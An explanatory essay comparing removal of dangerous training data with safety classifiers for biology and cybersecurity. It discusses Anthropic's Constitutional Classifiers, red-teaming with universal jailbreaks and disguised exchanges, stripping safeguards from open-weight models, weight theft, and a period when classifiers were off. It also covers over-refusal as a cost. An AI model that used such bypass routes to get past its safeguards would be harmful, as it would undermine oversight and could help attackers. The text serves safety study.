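# Safety classifiers as an alternative to removing training data in cybersecurity and biology

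## What can be filtered: the training data or the model's answers

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, including many about biology and computer security. A capable model can use what it learned to help a medical student or a network administrator, but it can also help someone who wants to spread a disease or break into the network. A developer can limit the harmful kind of help before or after training. With *data exclusion*, the developer removes texts on a dangerous subject before training so that the model does not learn them. Alternatively, the developer can train on everything and add *safety classifiers*, which are separate, usually smaller, automated systems that assess requests or answers and can stop the main model from responding. People use the word "filter" for both methods, but they act on different material at different times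 and fail in different ways.

### From a web page to an answer

A web page on which vaccine researchers explain how they grow a virus in the laboratory is *dual use*, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. The difference often lies in who asks and why. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, including Fable 5, uses live vaccines in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) to show how close good and bad purposes can be, because scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent in order to make one.

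The page enters the model during pretraining, the long first phase of training, which adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that it predicts each document a little better. Anthropic says that general-purpose models learn so much biology because their training data includes scientific papers, books and online discussions. Data exclusion has to happen before pretraining. The developer screens the collection with keyword lists, trained classifiers or both, and drops the page if it looks too dangerous. Some developers filter their data this way for other reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details, and leaves detection of individual harms to future versions.

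Removing a document from the training data does not guarantee that the model will lack the knowledge in it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey of safeguards by an industry body of AI developers, warns that a model can gain a worrying ability from a combination of documents that each look harmless. After pretraining, a developer can attempt *unlearning*, which is further training to erase a subject, but the Forum notes that modest effort may bring the knowledge back.

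If the vaccine page stays in the training data, the developer can still train the model to refuse during post-training, a shorter phase after pretraining that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. One way is to collect dangerous requests, pair each with a polite refusal and train the model to imitate the pairs. Another is to have people compare answers and reward the model for the kind they prefer. This training makes the model less likely to give out the page's contents, but they remain in its parameters. Further training can therefore undo the refusals, and a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, can sidestep them. Beam's developers used refusal training alongside their data cleaning. They trained one copy of the pretrained model on safety material alone and another for general ability, and merged what the two had learned into a single model.

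If a user asks how to grow the virus, a classifier can read the request and intervene before the main model answers. The intervention can be milder than ending the conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes giving the main model extra instructions to steer its reply. With Fable 5, a flagged biology request goes to a less capable model, a practice called *fallback*.

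A classifier that checks the main model's answers can cut off a dangerous one even when the question looked innocent. But it can miss answers that look harmless without the question that produced them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attackers exploited this gap in tests, and that the company replaced its separate request and answer classifiers with an *exchange* classifier, which judges the two together.

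Even a whole exchange may be too little to reveal harmful intent. Someone planning harm may ask fifty questions, each of which a graduate student might ask. The developer can look for such patterns later in stored traffic. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that this review can use stronger classifiers because no user is waiting. In one of its techniques, the company summarises individual interactions and then searches the summaries for patterns across an account. This comes too late to take back an answer, but it can stop a project that needs more answers. It also lets people make a judgement about the account holder. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible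 biological weapons*.

The Frontier Model Forum separates safeguards that change the model's parameters, such as data exclusion and refusal training, from safeguards in the surrounding system, such as classifiers and later review. This distinction matters a great deal for *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) released examples, which they had trained to study data exclusion in *Deep Ignorance*. Nobody can enforce a classifier around a copy on someone else's computer, because the new owner can leave it out. Refusal training is part of the downloaded parameters, but users can remove it. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, reports that her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to strip the safeguards from open-weight models. Data exclusion is more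 likely to survive release, because an attacker would have to add the missing knowledge rather than unlock knowledge the model already has.

### One tool, two jobs

Data exclusion usually relies on a classifier too. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score every document in a training collection for harmful information about weapons, removed the documents above a chosen score and trained new models from scratch on the rest. The classifier they chose was a small language model that they had trained on labelled harmful and harmless text. It belonged to the same family as the classifiers that guard Anthropic's deployed models, so the software for the two jobs can be nearly identical.

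A document classifier runs over the collection once, before the model exists and without information about who will later ask about the subject, so its rating of the vaccine page has to apply to every future user. A safety classifier evaluates a particular request, perhaps with the conversation leading up to it, but it has to check every exchange while the user waits. Expense limits both methods. Chen and colleagues found that a large model sorted their test documents best, but running it over the whole collection would have cost too much. For live systems, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's exchange classifier, describes computing cost and the refusal rate as constraints that a developer must balance.

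Mistakes also have different consequences. If a document classifier wrongly removes a harmless page, no user sees an error message, but the model may be slightly worse at virology, and the developer may never find out why. Removed text can often be replaced, however. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered collection from a larger pool so that it held as many examples as the unfiltered one. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which relied on a list of suspect terms, removed 8.42% of documents from the main training phase. A live classifier that blocked 8% of all conversations would drive customers away. The two percentages measure different things, so neither can be used to judge whether the other is acceptable.

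### Thresholds, errors and rare harms

Most classifiers produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses a *decision threshold* above which the system acts. For a safety classifier, a *false positive* is a harmless exchange that it flags, and a *false negative* is a harmful exchange that it lets through. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful and harmless exchanges, so false negatives fall and false positives rise. Only a better classifier can reduce both at once. A developer may deliberately set the threshold low enough to block some probably harmless requests as a *safety margin*, as Anthropic does for cybersecurity on Fable 5.

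The share of flagged exchanges that are false alarms at a given threshold depends heavily on how rare the harm is. In an illustrative example with an invented count of harmful exchanges, 10 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 0.05% of the rest.

- Harmful exchanges that it catches: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 on average, so fewer than 10.
- Harmless exchanges that it flags: 999,990 × 0.0005, or about 500.
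- Share of flags that are correct: 9.5 / (9.5 + 500), a little under 2%.

A classifier with an error rate of one in two thousand on harmless traffic is thus wrong about 98% of the time when it raises an alarm. Nothing has malfunctioned. There are simply 100,000 times as many harmless exchanges for it to be wrong about. (The rates are similar to ones that Anthropic has published for its weapons classifiers, though the 95% there comes from an older system than the 0.05%.)

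If the false-positive rate rises to 1%, the classifier flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges for the same 9.5 harmful ones, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is correct. A developer would accept this only in return for fewer misses. If the lower threshold raises detection from 95% to 99%, the classifier catches 0.4 more harmful exchanges per million and raises 9,500 more false alarms, or nearly 24,000 for each additional harmful exchange caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a missed exchange could lead to, which these figures don't measure.

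The effect of false positives also depends on what happens after a flag. If every flag leads to an outright refusal, 10,000 false positives will annoy 10,000 users. Most of those users will notice nothing if a flag instead triggers a check by a slower, more accurate classifier, so Anthropic's newer system can tolerate a fairly high rate of false positives in its first stage.

The false positive rate across all traffic understates how often a biology classifier flags biologists' harmless questions, because it also counts unrelated requests, such as soup recipes, which are rarely flagged. If 10,000 of the million exchanges concerned biology and all 500 false positives were among them, biologists would have 5% of their harmless questions flagged, a hundred times the overall rate of 0.05%.

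The miss rate can also mislead, because misses are not independent of each other. Anthropic expected in its 2025 safeguards report that a non-expert would need dozens of answers, over weeks or months, to make progress towards a weapon. If each harmful request had an independent 5% chance of slipping through, three in a row would succeed once in 8,000 attempts, and dozens in a row almost never would. But an attacker who finds a prompt that works will use it again, and a *universal jailbreak*, which works across a whole class of harmful requests, would make the 95% block rate nearly irrelevant for that attacker. Developers therefore test for universal jailbreaks as well as counting single misses.

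### Why biology and cybersecurity

In both biology and cybersecurity, material that could help someone cause severe harm is also used in a great deal of legitimate work. The two fields differ in how often the harm happens and in what defenders need.

Biological attacks are potentially catastrophic but so rare that the danger is hard to measure. Anthropic acknowledges in its safeguards report that nobody can yet quantify the risk of AI-assisted weapons from real-world statistics. Guerra adds that getting information out of a model is only a small part of an attack, because an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. The case for strict safeguards rests instead on how bad the worst outcome could be and on signs that the other steps are getting easier. Anthropic cites cheaper synthesis of genetic material, standardised reagent kits and easy access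 to laboratory equipment. If those trends continue, lack of know-how will make up a larger share of the obstacles that remain.

The relevant measure is then *uplift*, help towards causing harm that a person could not have got from other sources. A February 2026 study by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, counts a model as giving novices uplift if they perform better with it than with the internet alone. Uplift changes as the other sources change. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw before anyone else would have given an attacker uplift, but one that finds it today provides none because every standard scanner already detects it.

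Cyberattacks, by contrast, are frequent. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes cyber risk as "already here and accelerating", with attackers trying out AI-driven methods. There is more evidence to learn from than in biology, and most single incidents do far less damage than a pandemic would. Cyber requests are difficult to classify because defenders use attackers' techniques every day. A company may hire a penetration tester to break into its own systems, gain higher privileges and move from machine to machine, as an intruder would. According to Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 safeguards, the difference is the context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose authorisation. A classifier that sees only text may receive the same request from a penetration tester and an attacker.

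False positives, where a classifier blocks a legitimate request, do different harm in biology and cybersecurity. A biology student who gets a weaker answer loses time, and a vaccine researcher may lose more, but a security engineer who is refused help may leave open a vulnerability that an attacker later finds. Blocking too much can therefore make systems less safe. Developers have a stronger case in biology for accepting many false positives to avoid one false negative, although doing so can delay medical research and the right balance is debatable.

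When the text of a request cannot show who is asking, a developer can vet its users. *Trusted access* gives vetted users a version of the model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity verifies the identity of individual defenders and relaxes the safeguards that dual-use work might trigger. Its highest tiers offer GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that OpenAI trained to refuse less and to help with tasks such as analysing compiled software for malware without the source code. A separate OpenAI programme for the life sciences lets selected institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas after a review of their biosafety, their security and the intended use. Vetting also has limits, and OpenAI says that it may restrict GPT-5.4-Cyber when it knows little about the user or the purpose, as happens when customers reach the model through another company's platform.

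## Why a developer might keep the data and screen the answers

Anthropic considered excluding training data to defend against chemical and biological weapons but decided against it. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at the company, explained the decision on X in 2026. He wrote that removing only texts directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do, and that removing enough to matter would probably have taken out a very broad range of biology and chemistry. He expected exclusion to become even less useful as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers, partly because it can update them when a new jailbreak appears.

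Wei's reasons belong to a longer argument, which makes five claims:

- Useful and harmful skills come from the same texts, so exclusion either costs too much or removes too little.
- A developer can change a classifier after training the model.
- A classifier can treat users differently.
- A classifier still applies when dangerous knowledge comes from a web search or a file.
- A developer that hosts its own model can check every exchange.

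### The same texts teach both skills

A developer that wants to remove knowledge of biological weapons has to decide how much related biology to remove with it. A narrow filter leaves most of virology in the training data, and a capable model may be able to infer some of the missing knowledge from that. Models can also learn a subject from scattered fragments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that learned from English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French. Its developers could get basic French out of it. A filter that judges whole documents would have to discard a lot of English to remove those few words.

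The overlap may be greater in cybersecurity. To find a vulnerability, an attacker has to work out how a program will behave when given input its author did not expect. Programmers do much the same when they fix bugs, so a model could become good at attacks by learning ordinary programming.

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material but kept general coding skills. Moonshot reported that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, against 90.5% for a similar version without the removal. Its failure rate was twice as high, but it still succeeded about nine-tenths as often. It also beat the previous Kimi model, so one generation of general progress outweighed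 the removal.

Nobody has independently verified those scores, and the removal may have been partial. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that it took place in two phases after pretraining: mid-training, which uses more carefully selected texts, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks for rewards. If the much larger pretraining collection kept its security texts, the remaining 81% may come as much from those texts as from general programming skill.

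In biology, however, published experiments favor removing the data. *Deep Ignorance* and Chen and colleagues both report that doing so reduced dangerous knowledge with little harm to other abilities. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a harmless stand-in, found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, although the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues' study came from Anthropic itself, less than a year before Wei's much less hopeful account.

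When the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt shared Wei's explanation with others in the field, Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed it but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their mind about filtering in either direction. He asked how much harmless knowledge Anthropic's models had lost compared with an unfiltered model, and whether the company had used a simple list of banned terms or several stages of filtering. He also asked whether it had run these experiments at all or extrapolated from simpler ones, and what it had replaced the removed documents with. In his own work, adding extra general biology texts had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

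The two sides may partly be measuring different things. O'Brien's results came from models of about 7 billion parameters and relied heavily on multiple-choice tests, whose limitations he acknowledges. Wei was asking whether exclusion could make a far more capable model, equipped with tools, unhelpful to someone building a weapon. A model could fail the multiple-choice tests and still be too helpful by that standard. But Wei's post contains no figures, so outsiders cannot check his conclusion. A footnote in the version Greenblatt shared also leaves open excluding some material from training, namely subjects with little legitimate use and research on how to control AI systems.

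### Changing the safeguard after training

A developer must choose what to exclude before pretraining, when it does not yet know how capable the model will be or what attackers will try. If it later finds that it removed too little, it can train a new model or attempt unlearning, the effects of which may not last. A classifier is a separate system, so the developer can retrain it without changing the main model. The paper that preceded *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes this flexibility as an advantage of training classifiers from written rules. When a threat changes, the developer edits the rules and generates new training examples from them.

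This flexibility lets a developer act before it is sure of the danger. Anthropic put its stricter weapons safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. It said that it wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary, that it expected to refine them, and that it might withdraw them if further tests showed the model was less capable than it feared. A developer that had excluded data as a precaution could not have reversed its decision as easily.

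Developers can also tighten the safeguards as models improve. WDBO, a Florida radio station, quotes Anthropic as saying that the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons, because those models were well short of being able to help a sophisticated user. Anthropic says the evidence for its current models is no longer so clear.

But a company can loosen a safeguard as quickly as it can tighten one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards on one of its public models this year. That may well have been right, given how many harmless questions a strict classifier blocks, but the public has to trust the company's judgement each time. Removing the data from training commits the developer for as long as it uses the model. It also avoids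 the gap between the discovery of a jailbreak and the classifier's next update, when an attacker can collect answers that the developer cannot take back.

O'Brien points out that a filtered model can learn the missing subject if it gets enough data, so a developer that removed too much can restore some of it through further pretraining. Removing too little is hard to repair, which could be a reason to exclude generously at first and add material back later. However, adding it back requires more training and new safety tests, and it gives the knowledge to everyone who uses the updated model.

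### Different rules for different users

A hosted service can run one model under a strict classifier for the public and a looser one for people it has vetted. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan already let some users access models whose output its weapons classifiers did not restrict. Filtering the training data does not allow this, because the model lacks the knowledge no matter who is using it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument". To offer one version that could discuss advanced virology with a vetted laboratory and another that could not, the company would have to train two models, which it considers prohibitively expensive at the scale of its largest ones.

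O'Brien thinks a developer could get two versions of a model from one main training run by pretraining it on filtered data and then copying it. One copy would go through ordinary post-training and serve the general public, which he puts at more than 99% of users. The other would continue pretraining on the removed texts and be available only to registered users, such as biologists. The extra training could be modest if the removed texts are a small part of the training data, as they were in *Deep Ignorance*, though the second copy might have to train on them several times.

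Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have been working on another approach to the problem, called GRAM. The method stores what a model learns about each dual-use subject in a separate part of the network, which the developer can delete or leave in place. With four subjects, one training run therefore gives 16 (2⁴) possible versions of the model. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its public models.

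If O'Brien's proposal or GRAM works at full scale, classifiers will no longer be the only affordable way to give users different levels of help. Classifiers would still be more precise, because they can allow one question from a biologist and block the next, whereas a version of a model either has the knowledge or lacks it.

Both approaches create a less restricted version of the model that the developer must protect from unauthorized use. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at companies that label its training data had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for using its models. According to The Next Web, the key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes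 of finding out.

### Knowledge from outside the model

Even removing all the dangerous data would only control what a model learned in training. A user can paste a paper into the conversation or ask the model to search for one, and *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could use dangerous information supplied this way. A classifier can screen the exchange wherever the information came from.

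Wei gave the same reason for expecting exclusion to become less useful. He added that Anthropic had also tried to filter data of this sort, but that this "wasn't enough assurance against misuse". He didn't specify the data. He may have meant training examples that teach a model to do research, in which case the filtering would be another form of exclusion, or the material that the model's tools retrieve, in which case it would be closer to a safety classifier. He also didn't say how much assurance would have been enough, and classifiers don't offer complete assurance either.

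*Deep Ignorance* includes an argument against worrying about models that can search. If a search tool can find a dangerous text, an attacker can read it without the model, so the model provides little uplift. O'Brien found this persuasive in the summer of 2025, when most people used language models as chatbots, but he had changed his mind by the autumn of 2026. He wrote that he knows how to program but still gets enormous help from the Claude agents that run his experiments. An attacker who has found a method may likewise need help to carry it out. O'Brien now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models, and he worries that his paper was too optimistic about it.

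Some people go further and argue that removing the data is redundant. A developer already needs a classifier, or a model that reliably refuses, to handle dangerous knowledge the model gets from outside its training data. If these safeguards work, they will also handle what the model learned in training. But this argument holds only if they work nearly all the time. If a classifier misses some dangerous exchanges, removing the data still helps because the model has to look up what it would otherwise have known. The search may fail, and it leaves another trace for the developer to notice.

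Classifiers are also difficult to apply when a model uses tools. An agent may read hundreds of files and write code for hours, and the developer has to decide how much of that material to give the classifier at once. With too little context, the classifier can miss the purpose of the work, but more context takes more compute to process.

### Control over every exchange

A company that runs a model on its own computers can inspect each request, store it for later review and close the account that sent it. Supporters of excluding training data accept that this control matters. EleutherAI, a research group that helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, says that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when all access to the model is through interfaces its developer monitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew a similar distinction in July 2026, writing that it is very difficult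 to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that a developer cannot withdraw the weights after release.

Moonshot's decision to exclude cyber data fits this distinction. The company plans to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November 2026, and a classifier would protect only Moonshot's own service. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot did not want the release to advance the frontier of cyber capability.

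A developer that hosts its model can check every exchange, but it can also fail to do so. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms through which contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often with checks too weak to stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

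Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during those months. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety tests, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could run this search because it still had the transcripts, which it would not have for a stolen or downloaded model. But the classifiers had been off for eleven months before anyone noticed, and Anthropic concluded that other such gaps had become more likely.

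A competitor can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called *distillation*. WDBO reports that Anthropic found a covert, industrial-scale distillation campaign. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on output from Anthropic's Fable. The original model's classifier can keep dangerous answers out of the copy's training data, but the copy does not include the classifier. If offensive cyber skill does grow out of general programming skill, the copy could learn some of it from harmless answers about code.

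### The case for removing the capability

Rathi and Radford argue that safeguards added after pretraining lead to a "perpetual cat-and-mouse game", because the capability is still in the model and attackers can reach it. They accept that companies with hosted models can also use classifiers, but point out that people have found cheap jailbreaks for those too. Wei concedes that removing the data is attractive, because a model that knew little about weapons could not help much with them, even if someone jailbroke it or stole its weights.

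A thief who copies the weights gets everything the model learned without the classifiers around it. The thief could be an employee. Greenblatt criticised Anthropic in May 2025 for narrowing its security standard about a week before it announced its new protections. The revised standard no longer required the company to withstand theft by employees who had any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic considered the change minor, but Greenblatt was less sure because outsiders did not know how many employees the change covered.

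Open release has the same effect as theft, on a larger scale. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in the growing cyber skills of open models, which it placed four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Excluding training data can reduce what a particular release adds to that risk, but it doesn't affect models that other developers have already released with the knowledge intact.

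People also favour excluding the data because an attacker can divide a harmful project into parts that look harmless. Searching for patterns across an account helps, but it may also flag legitimate researchers, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The problem is practical. Anthropic described five cases of dual-use biological research and banned accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

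If a user splits a harmful project into separate requests, removing training data helps only if at least one request needs the removed knowledge. The model will struggle with that request however innocently the user phrases it. But if every request draws on ordinary biology, a narrow filter will have deliberately kept the knowledge needed for all of them. A later review of the user's account might at least reveal how the requests fit together.

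Data exclusion can also be undone or fail. Someone who has the missing texts can restore the removed knowledge through further training, called *adversarial fine-tuning*, though *Deep Ignorance* found that this took far more effort than undoing other safeguards. Developers can also make mistakes when excluding data. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic had Claude review its August 2026 risk report, Claude pointed out that a data-exclusion mechanism had failed repeatedly and that some of the company's tests had leaked into training data. Those failures involved test material, but a filter for dangerous biology could fail in a similar way.

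### What exclusion adds to a classifier

A developer can both filter training data and screen answers with a classifier. OpenAI filtered hazardous material about weapons out of the pretraining data for GPT-4o, a hosted model, and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI later reused the same filters for an open-weight model. Rathi and Radford say that most leading developers do at least basic data filtering for safety. A company that already has a good classifier therefore has to weigh the additional harm that excluding data would prevent against the loss of useful knowledge.

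An example with invented numbers shows how the answer depends on how people access the model. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous requests, the classifier stops 95% of them, and excluding the data halves the number of remaining requests on which the model gives real help.

- Hosted model: 50 requests get past the classifier. Exclusion prevents 25 of them from succeeding.
- Open-weight model: all 1,000 requests avoid the classifier. Exclusion prevents 500 from succeeding.
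- Hosted model with a 2% chance of theft, after which all the requests go to the stolen copy: on average 0.98 × 50 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 69 requests avoid the classifier. Exclusion prevents about 35 from succeeding.

Excluding the data prevents twenty times as many successes for the open-weight model as for the securely hosted one, while legitimate users lose the same knowledge in both cases. This helps explain why Moonshot and Anthropic could weigh similar trade-offs and choose differently. Even a small chance of theft matters, since it accounts for 20 of the 69 unguarded requests in the third case.

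The example's weakest assumption is that excluding the data halves the model's help. Moonshot's removal cut successes on its cyber test by only about a tenth, while the small biology models in *Deep Ignorance* lost much more of the targeted knowledge. The benefit of exclusion would also shrink if the most capable attackers gave the model the missing texts themselves.

The companies that could measure how filtering affects the largest models have published little about it. O'Brien said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to study how filtering works as models grow but lacked the computing power. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources to filter their data but reveal very little about their pretraining, because of competition and worries about copyright.

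## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for weapons-related questions

Anthropic has published much more about the classifiers it uses than about the data exclusion it decided against. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company described one version in January 2025 and another that needs far less computing power a year later, and it paid people to attack both.

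### From written rules to a trained classifier

A classifier learns from labelled examples, but a developer can't easily collect thousands of genuine conversations about building weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated artificial ones instead. They started with a *constitution*, a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. Anthropic's example is allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A constitution for chemical weapons might allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals. Without the list of allowed content, the classifier would block too many harmless questions.

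The researchers then turned the constitution into a classifier in four steps:

1. They had a language model without refusal training write questions in every category, along with answers, and removed any cases in which it had refused anyway.
2. They multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks.
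3. They added a pool of harmless material from contractors to reduce false positives.
4. They trained a language model on the whole collection to predict whether a piece of text is harmful.

The classifiers improved when the researchers used larger models, more examples or more kinds of rewriting.

The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, so the answer classifier had to work before the answer was complete. At every *token* (a word or part of a word), it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer once the estimate passed a threshold. A single high score was therefore enough to stop the answer, however low the other scores were. Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier for this by gradually shifting the target from each token's own score to the highest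 score so far.

### The 2025 system and its costs

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by *red-teaming*, or having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of information that an unguarded model typically gave.

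The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and they received 113 reports. None of the reports reached half the unguarded model's score on all ten questions. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, for instance by earning points with very long answers, so the scores probably overstate how much useful information the participants obtained. The classifiers also stopped far more of the participants' prompts than refusal training did. In a sample of these prompts, about 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards, 14% against one with refusal training, and 0.5% with both classifiers added.

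But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for the company to release it. Sharma and colleagues then built a version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. This version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model's own refusals alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added.

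The paper's abstract gives these figures alongside the 3,000 hours of red-teaming, but the human attackers faced a different system, the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The researchers tested the improved version only with automated attacks. The 0.38-point increase is also uncertain, because it represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. When the researchers applied the improved method to all CBRN subjects, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

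In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a system guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Unlike a real attacker, participants had an automated grader to check whether each attempt had worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated the accounts that kept triggering them.

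### Reading the answer together with the question

The 2025 answer classifier was not given the user's question, so it could not tell whether an instruction such as "Leave it for ten more minutes, then let it cool" was about baking bread or making something dangerous. The request classifier also had a weakness, because it ran before the model responded. In later tests, attackers found requests whose purpose became recognisable only once the response had begun.

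Disguising an exchange makes the model less useful to the attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured this effect on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. A non-expert attacker would have trouble telling which answers were wrong. The difference between the two attacks still worried the researchers, because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

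Anthropic's remedy was the exchange classifier. It first reads the request alone, then checks the answer every few tokens as the main model writes it, taking the whole conversation into account. This required no special training because Anthropic's existing request classifier worked well in the new role. But that classifier was larger than the one that had been reading answers, so the new arrangement used about 50% more compute.

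Anthropic compared the designs in another round of red-teaming, with eight questions. It counted an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it drew answers to more than five of them that scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. At the separate classifiers' rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, so chance could explain much of the difference. The exchange classifier also took longer to break. Participants found four universal jailbreaks for the separate classifiers, after 27 hours of work on average, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

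### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive check

Nearly all conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a capable classifier on every one wastes computing power. In a *cascade*, a cheap classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The average cost per exchange is

c₁ + p × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, p is the share of exchanges that it passes on, and c₂ is the cost of the expensive check.

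Anthropic's first cascade used a small classifier, about a third the size of the larger one, and sent about 10% of traffic on to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per check, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43 units. Running the larger classifier on all traffic would take 2.3 times as much compute.

A false positive in the first stage only triggers a further check, but a harmful exchange that the first classifier misses never reaches the second, which uses more compute. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier tests. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage for biology only checks whether an exchange is about biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

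Anthropic measured a 5.4-fold reduction in compute compared with the exchange classifier. Most of the reduction came from a newer compute-intensive classifier and more efficient software, which had already cut compute by a factor of three. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than in the example. Red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities at almost exactly the same rate as before, so the reduction did not appear to weaken the protection.

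In the example, the first-stage check uses 0.33 of the 0.43 units of compute, or 77%, because it runs on everything. Making the second-stage classifier more efficient would therefore save little. To reduce the total much further, Anthropic needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

### A probe inside the main model

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*, which the following layers use to work out what to write next. A *linear probe* is a very small classifier that reads these numbers. It multiplies each activation by a weight that it has learned, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

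probability of harm = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

The a's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The main model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds only the multiplication and the sum. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this with running a separate classifier, using Google's open-weight Gemma models as an example. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier based on the 4-billion-parameter version would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

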